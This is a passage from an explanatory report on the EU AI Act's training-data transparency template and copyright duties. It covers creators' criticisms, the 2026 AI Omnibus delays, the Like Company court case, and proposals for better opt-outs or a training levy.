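| Opt-outs | Whether it signed the Code, and how it respected opt-outs |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoided or removed such content |

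Copyright is only one purpose of the form. The European Commission also expects it to help people whose personal data companies have used, researchers, and firms that build products on the models. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, and COMMUNIA likewise say that transparency about training data should not be only about copyright.

### What could a songwriter find out?

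In this invented example, a songwriter writes in Portuguese. Her recordings are on a streaming service, and her lyrics are on a large lyrics site and her own small website. A large AI company releases a song-generating model and completes the form honestly.

She learns from the general section that the company used over a million hours of audio, including music, and that some of it was in Portuguese. Her songs could be in the training data, but she can't tell from this whether they are.

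The public datasets give her the best chance of finding out whether her songs were used. If the company names a large collection of recordings and links to it, she may be able to search it for her own name. Finding a song there would be strong but not conclusive evidence that the company used it, since the company may have used only part of the collection. In that case, the company has to describe in general terms how it chose that part.

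Suppose the company also scraped two million domains. It must list 200,000 of them. The lyrics site is on the list, so she knows the company took text from there, but not whether it took her pages. Her own website is probably among the 1.8 million domains the company left out. She can ask about it, and the Commission recommends that companies answer, but they are free to refuse.

In the section on licences, the company ticks "yes" for audio and doesn't have to say who granted the licences. The Commission justifies this on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. But a songwriter's publisher may be a party without her being one, and she would then have to ask the publisher whether it had licensed her songs.

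She has reasons for suspicion and some questions to put to the company, but probably no proof about any particular song. Rights Alliance was therefore largely right to say in September 2025 that the final documents don't let rightsholders assess whether and how AI companies used their works. Bameule called the version proposed in May "fake" transparency. That would be too harsh a description of the final version, because dataset names and a long list of domains are real information.

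The Commission has a stronger legal argument than the July coalition, which claimed that the template betrays the Act. The Commission maintains that naming individual works would go beyond a "summary", and its list of domains is more specific than the "narrative explanation" in Recital 107. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, quotes Virkkunen calling the template "another important step towards trustworthy and transparent AI". Creators are more persuasive on usefulness, because the recital also says that the summary should help people enforce their rights, and the template's summary helps least when the work is obscure.

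The March signatories thought companies could provide meaningful transparency "with little technical or financial effort". Whether they are right depends on what companies would have to list. A company that runs a crawler can easily record every address it visits, so it could produce a complete list of domains or web pages with little effort, although it might regard the list as a trade secret. Identifying every song and its owners would be much harder, because web pages often lack information about who holds the rights. The template allows companies to list more domains, and even individual pages.

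Few companies had published a summary of their training content by January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, and older models had until 2027 to comply. The researchers scored the five documents on 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and easy to understand. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, got the best marks, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Microsoft had answered a question about its data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

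A company can get a good mark even if artists can't find their work in its disclosure. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, got a B+ and an A. The form requires very little detail about licensed data, so a company can complete it well without naming any licensors.

### Europe, culture and democracy

Creators also argued that weak rules would harm Europe as a whole. In an open letter to Virkkunen, Creators for Europe United, the separate German initiative, demanded transparency about all works used in training, adequate payment, enforcement "including against global tech companies", and a say for the creative industries in AI regulation. Otherwise, the group warned, "the main beneficiaries will be non-European tech companies" (Publishers Weekly). By mid-July the letter had more than 12,000 signatures.

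American companies would probably gain most from lax rules, because most of the largest developers are American. But the European developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs would gain too, and so might the European manufacturers and banks that asked for a pause because they want to use AI models. The letter's claim that developers "exclusively" benefit leaves out those users. Some of the money from stricter rules would also leave Europe, because Hollywood studios own copyrights.

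The creative industries cited their size to support their case. Creativity Works! put it at 6.9% of Europe's GDP and also at €253 billion a year. The two figures can't measure the same thing, since €253 billion is less than 2% of the EU's GDP of roughly €18 trillion. Both describe a large sector, but they don't show how much of it depends on how detailed a training summary is.

Van Thillo warned that without enforcement of the Act, "European culture and democracy will pay the price". McNamara explains the reasoning better, arguing that if chatbots give people the news without naming where it came from, publishers lose revenue, some close, and voters have fewer independent sources. He cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots to find news.

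The danger to publishers may be real, but the summary addresses only part of it. A chatbot usually answers questions about today's news by looking up articles at that moment, and the European Commission doesn't require companies to disclose material used this way unless the model is also trained on it. Disclosure might still help publishers sell licences for training, but McNamara notes that larger publishers, such as The New York Times, are signing deals while weaker ones are being pushed out. A small newspaper that finds its domain on the list still has little bargaining power.

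Creators did not present themselves as opponents of AI. SAA wrote that AI "can enrich human artistry", and some of the musicians in the July videos said they used it in their own work. Jesús Badenes of Planeta argued that enforcing copyright and developing AI should not be seen as "conflicting objectives". They may not conflict for a publisher willing to sell licences at a price AI companies will pay. But IPWatchdog reports that the musicians also argued that companies should not be allowed to train on their original works. An artist who wants to refuse altogether needs a working opt-out more than a market for licences.

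## What did simplification change, and what happened to the copyright rules?

The Commission refused a pause in July 2025 but left itself some room to change its mind. Agence Europe reported that the Commission was not opening the door to a general grace period "at this stage". The duties for general-purpose AI models, including the two on copyright, took effect on schedule on 2 August. On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act.

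### The AI Omnibus

The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus on AI or AI Omnibus, was part of the Commission's simplification agenda, a programme to reduce the burden of EU rules on business in the name of competitiveness. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once, though this one mainly amends the AI Act.

The biggest change in the simplification was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed new deadlines of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. It also wanted the power to apply the rules sooner if it decided the technical standards were ready.

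Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Without it, the first high-risk rules would have applied within a week.

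| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 53: copyright policy and training summary for new models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Article 53: training summary for older models | 2 August 2027 | No change |
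| Fines for breaches of Article 53 | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The changes did not roll back the copyright duties, but they weakened another rule. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, and they now only have to take measures to support such understanding. An unofficial guide to the changes, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that "Nothing already in force was rolled back".

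The Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Neither reason applied to the copyright duties in Article 53. The AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models, and the Code and the training-data template had been available to companies since July 2025. Creators disliked both documents, but if the Commission had still been revising them in November, industry would have had a much stronger case for postponing the copyright duties too.

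### What industry asked for

CCIA Europe welcomed the proposal on the day it appeared but thought it too narrow. One complaint in CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) was that the Commission had not fixed "problematic wording on the extraterritoriality of copyright provisions", which in the association's view conflicts with EU and international principles.

Two months later, CCIA Europe seemed to have dropped the issue. Its *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026) makes eight recommendations to the Parliament and Council, none about copyright. The association asked lawmakers to set fixed dates for the high-risk rules, allow a 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content, and extend the relief planned for smaller companies to all companies. It also urged them to "focus strictly on targeted improvements" so they could finish before August. A fight over copyright would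 have made that harder, which may be why the paper leaves it out.

CCIA got part of what it wanted. It had called the two proposed high-risk dates appropriate, and they became law. The Commission had offered six months for compliance with the marking rules, but the legislators shortened the period and set a deadline of 2 December 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. They also refused to abolish the registration of systems that companies have judged not to be high-risk. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus*, a press release about the May deal, describes the high-risk delay as "the bare minimum". CCIA Europe's policy lead, Boniface de Champris, complained of "so few results".

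### Training outside Europe

The wording CCIA objected to is in Recital 106 of the AI Act. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that under this recital, a provider needs a policy for respecting EU opt-outs even if it does its text and data mining outside the EU. Without this requirement, a company could avoid European opt-outs by training in a country with laxer rules and gain an advantage over competitors that train in Europe.

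Copyright is territorial, so if a company copies a French novel onto a server in Virginia, American law normally decides whether it may do so. Like CCIA, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais sees a legal problem with the recital. He thinks it creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

Creators can reasonably answer that the EU sets conditions for many kinds of products made abroad and sold in Europe, and that a policy on opt-outs can be one of them, even if the copying was legal where it happened. But that argument would be stronger if the condition were in an article rather than a recital, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

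The final Omnibus almost certainly did not settle this. EU amending laws normally leave the original law's preamble unchanged. The legislators could have addressed the matter in Article 53 instead, but they did not change its two copyright duties.

Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy* reports that the US Department of Justice intervened in the dispute between The New York Times, OpenAI and Microsoft. On 1 September 2026 it asked a Manhattan court to treat the training of large language models as fair use, a rule of American law that can allow copying without a licence. If American courts agree, a developer that trains in the United States may not need permission there, and Recital 106 would be one of the few legal reasons for it to respect a European opt-out. The requirement to summarise training content is more secure because it does not depend on the recital, which concerns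 only the copyright policy.

### Did the Omnibus hurt authors?

Five days after the provisional deal, the European Writers' Council, a federation representing 250,000 writers and translators, condemned it. Its response, *The importance of acting quick; but for who?* (2026), describes the Omnibus as deregulation that would mostly favour large non-European tech companies, and says that parts of it "perpetuate" existing violations of authors' rights.

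The writers mainly objected to the delay of the high-risk rules, which they said would in crucial cases move from August 2026 to August 2028. The longest delay is actually 16 months. They seem to have combined the old date for one group of systems with the new date for the other. More importantly, the high-risk rules don't require anyone to disclose training data or respect an opt-out.

The statement overlaps most with the Omnibus on labelling, because authors have an interest in readers knowing which texts a machine wrote. The legislators delayed the labelling requirement by only four months, and only for systems already on the market.

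*Stay True to the Act* also warned against "any measure" that would free large companies from asking authors for permission, paying them, or labelling AI output. This warning is about what lawmakers might do. The Omnibus doesn't release companies from any duty to ask or pay. Its beneficiaries aren't mostly foreign either, as European manufacturers and banks had also asked for a delay.

Their complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss. They criticised the lack of a thorough impact assessment and of a public consultation open to everyone affected. The legislators mention consultations in the preamble, but authors may have had little part in them.

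### Enforcing and revising the rules

Blankvoort and colleagues found four training summaries in January 2026. These are poor evidence of how companies behave now, because the AI Office couldn't fine companies until August.

The European Commission described its enforcement plans in a reply to the Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The AI Office will check whether a company's summary follows the template, even if the company did not sign the Code.

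The reply also shows that the Commission regards neither the Code nor the template as final. It intends the Code to change with practical experience and will review the template "where necessary". It also promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement. The Commission does not go as far as the creators, who believe the template betrays the Act, but this promise suggests it is not sure that the summaries are enough.

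The Code's promise on opt-out methods other than robots.txt requires an agreed list of those methods. The Commission consulted on such a list from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*.

It was also finishing a study of a central EU opt-out registry that would use digital fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the content of a song or picture and can use to recognise copies. A musician could register a recording once, and a company could then recognise it on any website, which isn't possible with robots.txt.

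### From the AI Act to copyright law

While the Omnibus was going through the Parliament, MEPs dealt with copyright separately. On 10 March 2026 they adopted a resolution, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), on the basis of a report by Axel Voss, the German MEP. In the Commission's summary, they found that existing law, including the AI Act, was not sufficient to deal with licensing and possible infringement. They asked for:

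- full enforcement of existing EU law
- measures to make voluntary licensing easier
- more transparency
- fair remuneration for rightsholders
- attention to the press, which has little control over how AI services use its articles

The Writers' Council adds that MEPs wanted the exception for text and data mining to be clearer, and full transparency about the European works that companies use to develop AI outside Europe.

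The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which alone can propose EU laws. But on 13 May, six days after the Omnibus deal, the Commission asked for evidence on possible changes to copyright law. One question was whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data, and a legislative proposal could follow in early 2027 (MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026)). Creators had been asking the Commission about this access for over a year.

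A more detailed consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. It also covered online piracy of live events, payments to musicians and music producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has one part on AI licensing and enforcement and another on AI imitations of performers.

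### The first court case

On the day the consultation closed, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave his opinion in the court's first case on generative AI. In that case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of using articles from its news sites for the Gemini chatbot. The publisher's main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

The Commission had told the Parliament that the Court would use this case to interpret the text and data mining exception, but the Court may not do so. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The alleged infringements date from June 2023 to May 2024, before any company had to publish a summary of its training data. Even now,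 a summary might not list a small regional website.

Szpunar nevertheless discusses training in case the Court wants to address it. He thinks the exception generally permits training unless the rightsholder has opted out (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). If the Court agreed, the many rightsholders who dispute this reading would suffer a serious defeat, and the opt-out would become more important.

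Szpunar's view is more favorable to publishers when a chatbot looks up articles to answer a question. He thinks this can infringe their rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows an article's wording and presentation so closely that nobody needs to read the original.

The judges don't have to follow Advocate General Szpunar's opinion. Quintais notes in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are already pending.

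### Better opt-outs or a levy?

The proposals for new copyright rules differ mainly on whether to repair the opt-out or replace it.

The Writers' Council wants companies to ask permission first, which would mean changing the 2019 directive. It demands authorisation, remuneration and transparency, nearly the same three words the Stay True to the Act campaign used.

CCIA wants to keep the opt-out but worries about how the Commission will implement it. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on CCIA's blog, Wham (2026) argues against making ineffective opt-out tools compulsory, saying this would make AI development harder and more expensive, and prefers international standards. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) also defends the opt-out, as a compromise that lets AI companies work without a licence for every item while owners keep some control. Biga openly acknowledges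 that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He also accepts that the opt-out works only if everyone can tell when a reservation is valid, and wants reservations to be standard and machine-readable.

Creative Commons agrees about the need for a standard and would add an EU registry. It complains in *Key Issues* (2026), its outline for the consultation, that AI companies don't respect even existing tools such as robots.txt. It also wants better practices for completing the AI Act's template, and a levy to support open sources of information. The levy would not give individual rightsholders a right to payment.

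The most far-reaching proposal is in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future. Any company that sells access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of its revenue from those sales into a European fund. In return, it could train on anything publicly available, and individual opt-outs would no longer apply. Most of the money would go to creators and other rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects would get the rest.

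The plan would avoid two problems that the AI Act leaves open. A company's duty to pay would depend on its sales in Europe, not on where it had trained its model. A songwriter wouldn't need to prove that a company had copied her songs, because the company would owe the money anyway. Open Future argues that licensing can't do this, since deals are mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders.

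Copyright owners could no longer withhold consent to AI training unless they put their work behind a paywall or some other barrier. That option would not help a songwriter whose lyrics are on someone else's open website. Artists who want to refuse AI training altogether would be worse off than they are today.

The idea has some support among developers. Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026, and Open Future consulted both Mistral and Black Forest Labs. A year earlier, the heads of both companies had signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. A levy would cost them money, but it would give them legal access to a great deal of material without negotiation.
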